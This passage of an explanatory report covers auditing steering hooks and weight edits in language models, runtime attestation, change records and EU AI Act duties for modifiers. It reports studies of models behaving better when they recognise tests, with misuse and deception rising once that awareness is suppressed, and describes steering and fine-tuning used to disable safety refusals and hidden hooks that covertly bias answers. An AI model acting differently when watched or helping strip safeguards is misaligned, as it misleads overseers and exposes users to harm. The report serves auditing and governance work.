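| Instruction in the prompt | Same | Still valid | Nothing |

An auditor who has both the original and the edited weights can often tell what kind of edit someone made. In the earlier projection example, the difference between the two matrices had rows $(1.8, 2.64)$ and $(2.4, 3.52)$. The second row is four thirds of the first, so the difference is a single column multiplied by a single row. A projection along one direction always leaves this pattern, and the column is $d$ for every matrix edited.

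### Which checkpoint came first

Public collections contain many versions of the same model, often with incomplete descriptions. An auditor may have two related checkpoints and not know which one came from the other. The distance between their weights doesn't show this, because it's the same measured from either one.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this with a third checkpoint from the same family, which they call a witness. They treat the weights of each checkpoint as a point. For checkpoints $A$ and $B$ and a witness $C$, they compute the cosine between the directions from $A$ to the other two:

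$$\text{overlap}(A; B, C) = \frac{(B-A)\cdot(C-A)}{\lVert B-A\rVert\,\lVert C-A\rVert}$$

They then do the same from $B$, and the checkpoint with the lower overlap is probably the parent. In a two-dimensional example, the parent is at $(0,0)$, its fine-tuned child is at $(3,0)$, and the witness, another model fine-tuned from the same parent, is at $(0,4)$. From the parent, the directions to the other two are perpendicular, so the overlap is 0. From the child, the directions to the parent and the witness are $(-3,0)$ and $(-3,4)$, so the overlap is $9/15 = 0.6$. The child's overlap is higher because the direction from the child to the witness points partly back towards the parent.

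Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language-model checkpoints from 16 families. The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 per cent of decisions with one witness, and in 99.4 per cent when averaging over all available witnesses. Two older methods that use no witness were correct in 76.9 and 74.4 per cent. The researchers scored all the methods against the parents that uploaders had declared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and some of those declarations may be wrong.

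The test can fail when the child has changed much less than the witness. Suppose the child is at $(0.1, 0)$ and the witness at $(1, 4)$. The overlap is 0.24 measured from the parent but −0.22 measured from the child, so the test picks the wrong model as the parent. This could happen with a small weight edit if the only witness is a heavily fine-tuned model. The experiments covered fine-tuned checkpoints and some merged, pruned and compressed ones, but no projections or other computed edits of the kind the firm might make. The method also leaves out the embedding and output matrices, so it would miss an edit made only to them.

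Li and colleagues don't claim that the method works against someone who deliberately disguises a checkpoint's history. The method also needs a witness, and the auditor must first establish that the models are related. On the same checkpoints, a separate test that compares models' outputs recognised 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

None of this can detect a hook, because the weights are the same with or without it.

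### What outputs can't show

Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that an auditor who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the weights or from code that runs alongside them, such as a hook. Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant favours a company's products because the company has paid for hidden changes to the output probabilities.

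To see how the proof works, suppose a model is about to name one of two parcel carriers. Its weights give carrier A a probability of 0.6 and carrier B 0.4, but customers get A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. Runtime code can produce this by adding the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities to each score:

$$s(A) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 0.288, \qquad s(B) = \log\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx -0.693$$

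Adding to a token's score before the softmax multiplies its probability, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. Here the code multiplies 0.6 by 4/3 and 0.4 by 1/2, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. These already sum to 1, so they need no rescaling.

A second model could have weights that give 0.8 and 0.2 directly, with no extra code. The two systems would give every answer with the same probability, so both would name carrier A about 8,000 times in 10,000 answers. More samples would estimate the 0.8 more precisely but would not distinguish the two systems. The same calculation works for any number of tokens and at every step of an answer, as long as the original model gives a nonzero probability to every token that customers see.

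Camargo proves this only for changes to the output scores and says that it extends "conceptually" to activation interventions. Activation interventions are more constrained, since a vector added at layer 24 shifts many scores at once, by amounts that depend on the prompt. But as shown earlier, some can also be made as weight edits, such as a projection applied to the residual stream throughout the model or, in GPT-2-XL, an added vector. For these, no one can tell from the outputs whether the change is in the code or in the weight file.

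Other hooks are harder to judge. No edit to a single matrix can reproduce a triggered hook, and it's unclear whether some other set of weights in the same architecture would give the same outputs on every prompt. Camargo assumes that such weights exist. This makes little difference in practice, because an auditor sees a limited number of answers and may not be able to distinguish two systems that differ only slightly.

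The paper has no experiments, and Camargo doesn't claim that any large provider is secretly steering its models this way.

### Looking behind the outputs

An inspector with access to the running program can often find out how the model was changed. They can hash the weights in memory, read the serving code, and send the same text through both the live system and a clean copy of the model, comparing the residual streams layer by layer. If the weights match and the streams agree until layer 24, then differ by the same vector at every token, the program is adding a steering vector at that layer. If the difference always lies along one line but varies in size, a projection is more likely. The inspection covers only the machine and period the inspector saw, so an operator could detach a hook beforehand and reattach it afterwards.

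For an open-weight model, an outsider can do a reference run by loading the published checkpoint and comparing its outputs with the service's. If the service returns token probabilities, the outsider can measure the difference directly. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 0.2 for the two carriers. If the service returns only text, the outsider has to count how often each carrier is named in repeated answers. In 50 answers, the published model should name carrier A about 30 times and the altered one about 40 times. The published model would name it 40 or more times in fewer than one in 200 such tests.

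A hook could cause a difference, but so could a hidden prompt, another checkpoint or different sampling settings. Finding no difference is also weak evidence against a triggered hook. If the trigger fires on one prompt in a thousand, a test with 300 random prompts has a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

Logs record what the operator says was running in November, which an inspection or reference run in March can't show. But the operator can leave out an entry or log one setting while running another.

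Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence of what a program loaded. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement about its contents with a key that the machine's operator can't extract. This is called attestation. Camargo proposes that the statement should take the form

$$R = \operatorname{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\ H(\mathcal{I}),\ H(\mathcal{S}),\ H(C),\ t\big)$$

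Here $K$ is the signing key and $H$ is a hash function. The statement covers the weights $\theta$, the runtime interventions $\mathcal{I}$, the sampling settings $\mathcal{S}$, the serving code $C$ and the time $t$. If the firm adds a steering vector, $H(\mathcal{I})$ changes, and anyone who knows the declared value can see the mismatch.

The formula omits the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the source of any documents the program retrieves, though Camargo includes both in a separate proposal for a deployment manifest. An attestation should cover both, since a hidden instruction could favour carrier A just as a hook could. Even then, matching hashes only show that the declared files ran, so someone still has to examine what those files do. Camargo notes that attestation can't show whether the declared policy is fair or lawful. The customer also has to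 trust the hardware's maker and needs evidence that their own answer came from the attested machine.

### A change record

The firm can avoid much of this investigation by recording each change before deploying it. Here is a record for its short-answer hook, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 42, with the time and the hash of record 41 |
| Base weights | a91f… |
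| Vector file | 5d20…, version 3 |
| Operation and strength | Addition, 1.5 |
| Layers | After layer 16 |
| Token positions | Answer tokens only |
| Trigger | None |
| Code version | Commit 8be4…, no unsaved changes, with library versions |
| Prompt and sampling | System prompt c07b…, temperature 0.7 |
| Customers | 5 per cent of those on phones |
| Reason | Answers too long for small screens |
| Test results | 85 tokens on average, 91 per cent of required facts present, no rise in harmful answers, full outputs saved |
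| Proposed by, approved by | Two different people |
| Rollback result | Logits back within tolerance after six minutes |

For a weight edit, the firm would record the weight file's hash before and after the edit, the matrices it edited, and the hash of the file that holds $d$ and $d^\top W$. Each stored answer should carry the number of the record in force at the time, so the firm can find every conversation, note and training example that the hook may have affected. The firm should also log each time it switches the hook on or off. The rollback result comes from the logit comparison described earlier, which the firm can run on a test server before release.

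The record should include hashes because model names are unreliable. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes a tool that finds security flaws in code and uses a small language model to explain them. One model's name suggested that it was specialised for security, but it was the general model with a different prompt and settings. Under a fixed request, its outputs were byte-for-byte identical to the general model's.

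A hash taken once isn't always enough. While Ghifiardi and Rachman were testing models on Ollama, a program for running models locally, it automatically converted two of them to new weight files for compatibility. The old files produced those models' first answers, and the new ones produced the rest. The test software had saved the hashes only at the start, so the original report listed files that hadn't produced most of the answers.

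They now check the hashes again after testing each model and treat the results as exploratory if anything has changed. For later tests, they plan to record the hash before and after every request and exclude runs in which it changes or is missing. The firm can hash the 16-gigabyte file when the program loads it, make the file read-only and attach that hash to each answer, so it doesn't need to hash the file again for each customer.

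The code version needs the same care. Ghifiardi and Rachman published a figure of 57 per cent for explanations that stuck to the evidence, but later couldn't reproduce it. They hadn't kept the individual outputs, and they had recorded the code version only at the end of the run, without noting whether there were unsaved changes. The run had begun before that version existed. Recording the version at the start as well would have shown that it had changed.

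#### Making the record hard to alter

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 41, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. The mismatch reveals the tampering unless the person who controls the log also recomputes the hashes in every later entry. To guard against this, the firm can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor.

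Akhtyamov proposes letting self-updating AI agents in credit screening change their instructions and tool-calling code, but not their model. The operator pins the model by having the program accept only a weight file with a particular hash. Akhtyamov argues that a weight update can't be broken down into named changes that a supervisor could review. That is fair for fine-tuning, but a projection is a weight edit with a known direction and strength, applied to a short list of matrices, so a supervisor can review it about as easily as a hook.

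The firm can use the log to audit a change, but needs more than the log to reproduce the model's behaviour. A provider may replace the model behind a service, or a search tool may return different results the next day. To repeat an old answer, the firm also needs the sampling settings, the conversation and any tool results. Akhtyamov suggests regularly running a fixed set of test prompts to catch changes that nobody recorded. That would help the firm too, especially after software updates.

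Akhtyamov tested the approval step in a simulation, with simple rules in place of language models. To pass, a change had to reduce one kind of error significantly and break at most 0.5 per cent of the cases that had been right. Of 7,449 proposed changes, 144 passed, and none of them increased the error rate on cases held back for checking. When the simulation accepted any change that reduced the errors visible to reviewers, 309 harmful changes passed. In 49 of 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged.

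This happened because reviewers saw every false alarm but checked only 5 per cent of the cases the system had cleared. The firm has a similar problem, because customers complain about long answers but may not notice when a short one leaves out a deadline. So its record should include test results for missing facts as well as length.

The approver also needs some independence. Ghifiardi and Rachman use separate people or programs to propose a change, run the tests, own the test questions and decide on release. They also don't let the person who decides on release be the only reviewer of their own work. A small firm may not have four people to spare, but it can at least have someone other than the hook's builder approve the hook.

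### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Auditors can also use activation interventions, for example to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness significant and adds that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

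If an auditor can find a direction associated with "this is a test", they can steer against it and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers used sparse autoencoder features and contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Steering made the model mention tests less often, and sometimes it also gave more misaligned responses.

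Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar test. Suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The later card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception and on leaving out important information.

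Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help real users with misuse than its test scores suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, comments that it shouldn't be so hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same internal signs during real attempts at misuse. If they are as strong as in the tests, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

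The steering may also have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz notes that it reduced how often Opus 4.6 talked about being tested more than it reduced unexpressed awareness. A small change in behaviour is therefore less reassuring, because the model may still have recognised the test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that reading a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

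Steering can also make behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. The random-vector control described earlier can test for this. If random vectors of the same length increase misuse just as much, the rise is weak evidence about the effect of evaluation awareness.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Even a well-controlled test leaves open whether the steered model resembles anything that could occur in normal use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that under certain assumptions, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. (A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. The function from prompts to activations doesn't.)

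Part of the argument is counting. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and each gives one activation at a given layer and token position. The space of activations has infinitely many points, so prompts can reach almost none of them. The other part is to show that steering doesn't happen to land on one of the points prompts can reach.

Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, a common choice in MLPs, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2 - 2x$ is zero only at 0 and 2, and a number drawn at random between −10 and 10 has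 zero probability of being either one.

So it's enough to find one set of weights for which the two activations differ. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for vectors computed as a difference of averages, which is how the firm built its own. If training starts from random weights, the steered activation then almost surely (with probability 1) matches no prompt's activation. Nikolaou and colleagues showed earlier that two different prompts almost surely give different activations and that ordinary training preserves this property. Mishra and colleagues use this result to extend their proof to trained models. They also show that a vector chosen to produce a match at one token almost surely fails to produce one at the next.

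The experiments used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but found no match for even the first token when the activations were steered. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and running that prompt without steering gave the ordinary answer. SipIt searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so these results don't rule out a longer prompt that would produce the steered activations.

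#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns exact matches, and an activation that no prompt exactly produces can still be ordinary. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would almost surely produce a state that no prompt reaches, but it would almost certainly leave the model's answer unchanged. How close prompts can come to a steered activation matters more for behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for later work.

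The proof also assumes exact real numbers, so its "almost surely" result is not proven for models, which run on rounded ones. If rounding erases every entry of a very small steering vector, as it erased much of the merged LoRA updates, the steered activation is identical to the unsteered one. Useful vectors are much larger, and in a test on a model compressed to 4 bits, the steered activations still did not match any prompt.

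The paper's proof covers only steering that adds a vector at every token, not projections or triggered hooks. A similar result seems likely for full projections, which set a component to exactly zero, because an ordinary prompt would probably do that only by coincidence.

The most important limit is that different activations can lead to the same text. The firm can get two-sentence answers from a vector or from an instruction in the prompt, even if the activations never match. Mishra and colleagues overstate this difference when they write in a caption that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour. Their own experiments include a counterexample of sorts, in which a small Llama model often stopped refusing, much as it did under steering, when they filled its prompt with enough examples of harmful answers. Its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

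The theorem suggests that suppressing evaluation awareness in the tests on Claude put the model in internal states that no conversation would reproduce exactly. The increase in misuse is therefore not an estimate of how often the released model will help with misuse. But ordinary conversations might lead to the same behaviour through other activations, so the result can't be dismissed as an artefact. Mishra and colleagues also mention a trial in which one steering vector gave Claude 4.5 a misalignment rate of 8 per cent, compared with almost none in standard tests. They cite the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, so that figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

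A model can also resist a text attack and still give way to steering. Mishra and colleagues tried a simple attack through text and a steering attack on seven models, using 572 harmful requests. On the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the text attack succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time and steering 99.0 per cent. On a version trained to withstand changes to its activations, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still worked 91.0 per cent of the time. (They counted successes by looking for certain phrases in the answers, which is a crude measure, and another text attack might have worked.)

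Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of result separately. For a model offered only through a text interface, the text result better shows what users can do. For an open-weight model, both results matter because anyone who downloads it can steer it as well as prompt it.

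## Control and legal duties when the weights are public

While the firm's model runs only on its own server, the firm decides whether the short-answer hook stays on. If it publishes the model, anyone who downloads a copy can decide for themselves. This hardly matters for answer length, but it is a weakness for hooks meant to make a model safer, because anyone with a copy can easily remove them.

Someone who changes another company's model may take on some of that company's legal duties. The main European test for this is how much computing power the change used, so a hook, which uses almost none, is unlikely to meet it.

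### Who can undo a change

| Actor | What they control | What they can undo | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own servers, its download page and its next release | Changes on its own service, if it kept the old files | Flaws and changes in copies that others have downloaded |
| Hosting service | The program and weights that serve its customers | A hook, prompt, adapter or new checkpoint, for all its customers at once | Changes in copies that run elsewhere |
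| Downstream modifier | Its own copy and any version it publishes | Its own changes, if it kept the old files or can download the original again | Its changes in copies that others took from it |
| End user of a hosted service | Their own prompts | Instructions they wrote themselves | Hooks and edits on the service |
| End user who runs the model locally | The weights and the program | Any hook, and any weight edit if they have the original file | Changes in other people's copies |

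One company can have several of these roles. The firm is a downstream modifier when it builds its hook, and a hosting service when it uses the steered model to answer customers. Its customers can ask for longer answers but can't detach the hook.

A developer that edits the weights before release keeps slightly more control than one that releases the original weights with a runtime hook. If it applies a projection to the weights and never publishes the originals, a downloader can't calculate what the projection removed. They can still edit the weights further, and later training may bring the old behaviour back.

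### Safeguards in the code and in the weights

Companies that serve closed models often use filters to block harmful requests or answers. A developer can publish such filters with an open-weight model, and an honest operator may want to use them. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the model can trivially disable a safeguard that sits outside it. For this reason, they leave such filters off their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. Anyone with the model can also trivially disable a steering hook that makes it more honest.

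Anyone who downloads a model with a safeguard in its weights and does nothing more gets the safeguard too. This protects against carelessness, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They argue that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of both.

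Developers can make harmful modification harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a modifier has to teach the model something new instead of releasing what it already knows. In some recent studies, filtering the data greatly reduced what models knew about topics linked to biological weapons, but one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. One multi-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the model's training compute but also removed many harmless documents.

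#### No recall

A developer that serves a model itself can withdraw a bad version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

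A corrected release helps only those who install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, contrast this with a hosted model, where the host can give every customer the fix at once. Many applications may also share one base model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.

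The developer also can't see what happens to downloaded copies, so it may not know who is using them, which hooks those users run or whether its safeguards are still there. A hosting service, by contrast, can look for signs of abuse and close a customer's account. The developer can't ensure that AI-generated content is labelled either. Tse and colleagues note that a service can add a hidden watermark as it generates text, but a local user can skip this step. If the developer builds the watermark into the weights, a user can remove it by fine-tuning, editing the weights or intervening during inference.

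The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from these models. But only one group has to remove the safeguards and share the modified model. Others can then download it, although they still need the hardware to run it.

Whether a developer should publish its weights also depends on the benefits. Outside researchers need access to weights and activations for much of their work on how models behave, including most of the steering experiments described so far. Tse and colleagues also list privacy, lower costs for small developers and better support for neglected languages, and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk. But a developer that relies on being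 able to switch something off loses that ability once the weights are public, so it needs to make the decision before release.

### What publishers leave undefined or undocumented

Ideally, a developer would decide in advance which test results rule out publishing a model. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They adopt a more general framework's red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. For open releases, they want capability tests to give warning sooner, because the developer can't count on controlling access later.

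If a developer measures a model's safety with a protective hook attached and then publishes the weights, the results apply only to copies whose users keep the hook. The developer should therefore also test the model without the hook and base the decision to publish on those results.

People who download a model usually learn about it from its model card, the description on the download page. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a card, 85.0 per cent stated a licence, and only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

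The researchers found safety information in 75.2 per cent of cases, but they searched for keywords on subjects such as information security and harmful bias, so a vague warning counted as much as a careful test. Many safety sections contained little more than statements that the model "may generate harmful content", with no details of how anyone had tested it or when it failed. More popular models were not noticeably better documented, as the number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in a model's documentation.

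According to Chae and colleagues, model cards most lack information about a model's origins. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, or use another model to score its answers, and the resulting model may inherit refusal habits or blind spots. Current cards rarely record these origins in a standard form. Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that covers the model's ancestry, how its developer trained it to behave, and how it performs in realistic safety tests.

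A firm that publishes a steered model would also have to state on the model card whether the hook is part of the recommended set-up, whether the published test results come from runs with the hook on, and how the model behaves without it. If the change is stored in the weights instead, the card should name the original checkpoint and link to the change record.

#### Rules that the licence undermines

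An acceptable use policy could forbid people to remove a safeguard, but the model's licence may allow it. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. A developer that tries to restrict those rights on a separate web page has a weak legal case, particularly if users never agreed to the restrictions. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

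Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, show the conflict. Most use Apache 2.0, but Alibaba also publishes a usage policy that the model cards and licences don't mention. Chae and colleagues therefore didn't count it. Counting it would have raised the share of models with a policy from 21.2 to about 40 per cent. Their reason is sound, because a downloader can hardly follow a policy that neither document mentions.

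One proposal is to write licences specifically for AI models, with usage rules built in. These would help against a company that wants to stay within the law, but would do little about an anonymous user who removes a safeguard at home, since the developer would probably never find out. Open-source licences are also basically copyright licences, and there is some doubt whether copyright covers model weights at all.

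### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, most duties fall on providers, roughly the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market. Deployers, essentially professional users, have fewer duties. The Act distinguishes models from systems, such as a chatbot with an interface. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model becomes the provider of that system, but this alone doesn't make it the provider of the model.

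Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have had to document their models, among other duties. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a firm that changes how a model behaves becomes the model's provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer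 performs.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it. In that case, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure, so the threshold is one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP (about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$) for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of $10^{25}$ FLOP (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$) for a model with systemic risk.

#### How far a hook falls below the threshold

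Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose the firm computes its steering vector from 100 pairs of texts of about 250 tokens each, which comes to 50,000 tokens. It then tries 15 combinations of layer and strength on 40 questions, at about 330 tokens per question and answer, which adds roughly 200,000. For a model with 8 billion weights, the total is

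$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 250{,}000 = 4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about one eight-millionth of the lower fallback value, even if running the model counts towards a test meant for training.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because it also involves calculating how to change the weights. The table uses this figure for LoRA too, which somewhat overstates the compute LoRA needs.

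| Change to a model with 8 billion weights | Tokens processed | FLOP | Times below the lower fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and tune a steering vector | 250,000 | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 8 million |
| LoRA on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, three passes | 1.5 million | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 460,000 |
| Full fine-tuning on 262,144 examples of 500 tokens, one pass | 131 million | $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 5,300 |
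| Training that just reaches the fallback | 694 billion | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 1 |

The third row is still thousands of times too small, even with as many examples as Glass and colleagues used to test whether their edit survived further training. The length of the examples is an assumption.

Storing a projection in the weights adds little to the compute total. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrices that write to the residual stream contain about 2.9 billion parameters. Removing a direction takes roughly four operations per parameter, or 12 billion in all, which is less than the model uses to process a single token. A hook and a permanent edit therefore get the same result under the compute test, although they differ greatly in who can undo them.

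The fallback can be stricter than the main test. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. A modifier who knows the original training compute would then have a threshold seven times higher than one who has to rely on the fallback. The difference doesn't affect the firm, which uses far less compute than either threshold.

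The Commission set the threshold this high because it expects a modification of that size to change a model enough to justify a provider's duties, and it doesn't want every small adjustment to bring them. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. If a modifier becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification. It might, for example, add information about the change and any new training data to the existing documentation.

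### The objection to counting compute

Hacker and Holweg argue that compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow data. They also give the example of an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original developer may know nothing about this, and the organisation would fall far below one third of the compute. Nobody would then have to assess the risks of the new model. (They wrote about the draft on which the Commission had consulted, but the one-third test is also in the final guidelines.)

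*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) extends the point to knowledge editing and activation steering, both of which can change behaviour with negligible compute. The earlier safety tests support this, since Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector weakened a model's refusals.

Hacker and Holweg consider three ways to draw the line:

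- Treat every fine-tuning run as substantial until thorough tests show that the risks haven't changed. This fits the Act's focus on risk, but many small companies couldn't carry out the tests.
- Use the compute threshold alone. This is clear and cheap, but misses small changes with large effects.
- Combine the threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured look at what might go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major risk.

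They prefer the third. Under it, a system that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive wouldn't normally make its operator a model provider, but one that uses a nuclear oversight agency's files might. A system prompt would usually be insubstantial too, unless it told the model to deceive people or write hate speech.

This scheme does not clearly cover hooks. Hacker and Holweg write that a substantial modification generally requires a change to the weights, which would seem to exclude steering. But they make exceptions for prompts and retrieved documents that create a major risk, though neither changes the weights. It would be odd to exclude a steering vector that creates the same risk.

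If the model leaves out a payment deadline to keep an answer short, the firm's service is at fault. Hacker and Holweg discuss a similar case, in which a maintenance assistant relies on outdated manuals and a worker gets hurt, and leave it to ordinary liability law. If the vector instead makes the model give instructions for something seriously dangerous, the risk is much closer to those the rules on models are meant to control.

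A practical weakness of their test is that a scan finds only what someone thinks to look for. In their examples, the warning sign is usually visible in the data or the purpose, such as hate speech or nuclear files, but an instruction like "Make the output valid JSON" contains no such sign. A scan on paper would probably have passed Xiong and colleagues' vector, and only running harmful requests through the steered model would have revealed the problem. The scan for a hook therefore needs to include at least a short safety test, which brings back part of the burden that the hybrid was meant to avoid.

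The legal footing is also uncertain. The Act's rule on modification mentions high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy, supported by one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that aren't binding on their own). They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Commission's guidelines don't bind that court. On the text as it stands in late 2026, the firm has good reason to think that its hook doesn't make it a model provider, but it can't be certain.

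Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model should count as the model's provider, even if it changes nothing. Here too they extend a rule for high-risk systems. If they are right, the firm could also become a provider by naming its assistant after itself, so it would do better to use an invented name.

#### Liability

A company with no duties as a provider may still have to pay for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They want the same test to determine who becomes a new provider and who becomes a new manufacturer. Ordinary negligence law can apply even to smaller modifications.

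In a dispute, the unmodified model is useful evidence. If it behaves properly under the same test conditions and the modified one doesn't, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to blame the modification. To run this comparison, the firm can switch its hook off, but it must also clear the cache and use the same prompts and settings. If it edited the weights, it needs the checkpoint from before the edit.

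### High-risk systems

The rules differ for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to such a system becomes its provider. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment (the check before the system goes on the market) didn't cover it, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how much compute the change used.

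This definition can include a hook. Suppose a company buys a system that summarises job applications and uses a hook to add a vector that shortens the summaries. If the shorter versions leave out career breaks for some applicants and relevant experience for others, the vector may affect the accuracy that the Act requires. It doesn't matter that the company can remove it in a second. But if the original provider had tested both settings and included them in its assessment, switching between them shouldn't count as a substantial modification.

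A company can also become a high-risk provider without changing the model. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a human resources department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates. This gives a general system a high-risk purpose, so the company becomes a provider even if people check every result. A colleague using the firm's customer-service model to sort job applications is therefore a greater concern than the strength of its steering vector.

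These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Runtime changes that last

A hook can be worth reporting even though it is removable. If a firm's start-up script loads the same vector every morning for two years, customers get a lasting change.

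The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues gives companies a way to describe this. It classifies 48 ways of adapting a trained model by six questions: what changes, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model, and in what type of model. For duration, it lists steering as "transient", since the effect on the activations disappears by itself. It lists a maintained store of steering vectors as "version-persistent", along with standing prompts and document collections. These leave the weights unchanged, but replacing one of them changes the system.

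Their main example is a hospital that uses a language model to draft radiology reports. The hospital adapts the model in three ways, none of which is steering. The last row of the table below adds a hypothetical steering vector that shortens the reports.

| Adaptation | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter trained on 5,000 of the hospital's reports | A trained module beside the base weights | Permanent until the next planned update |
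| Passages retrieved from clinical guidelines | The model's input | Version-persistent |
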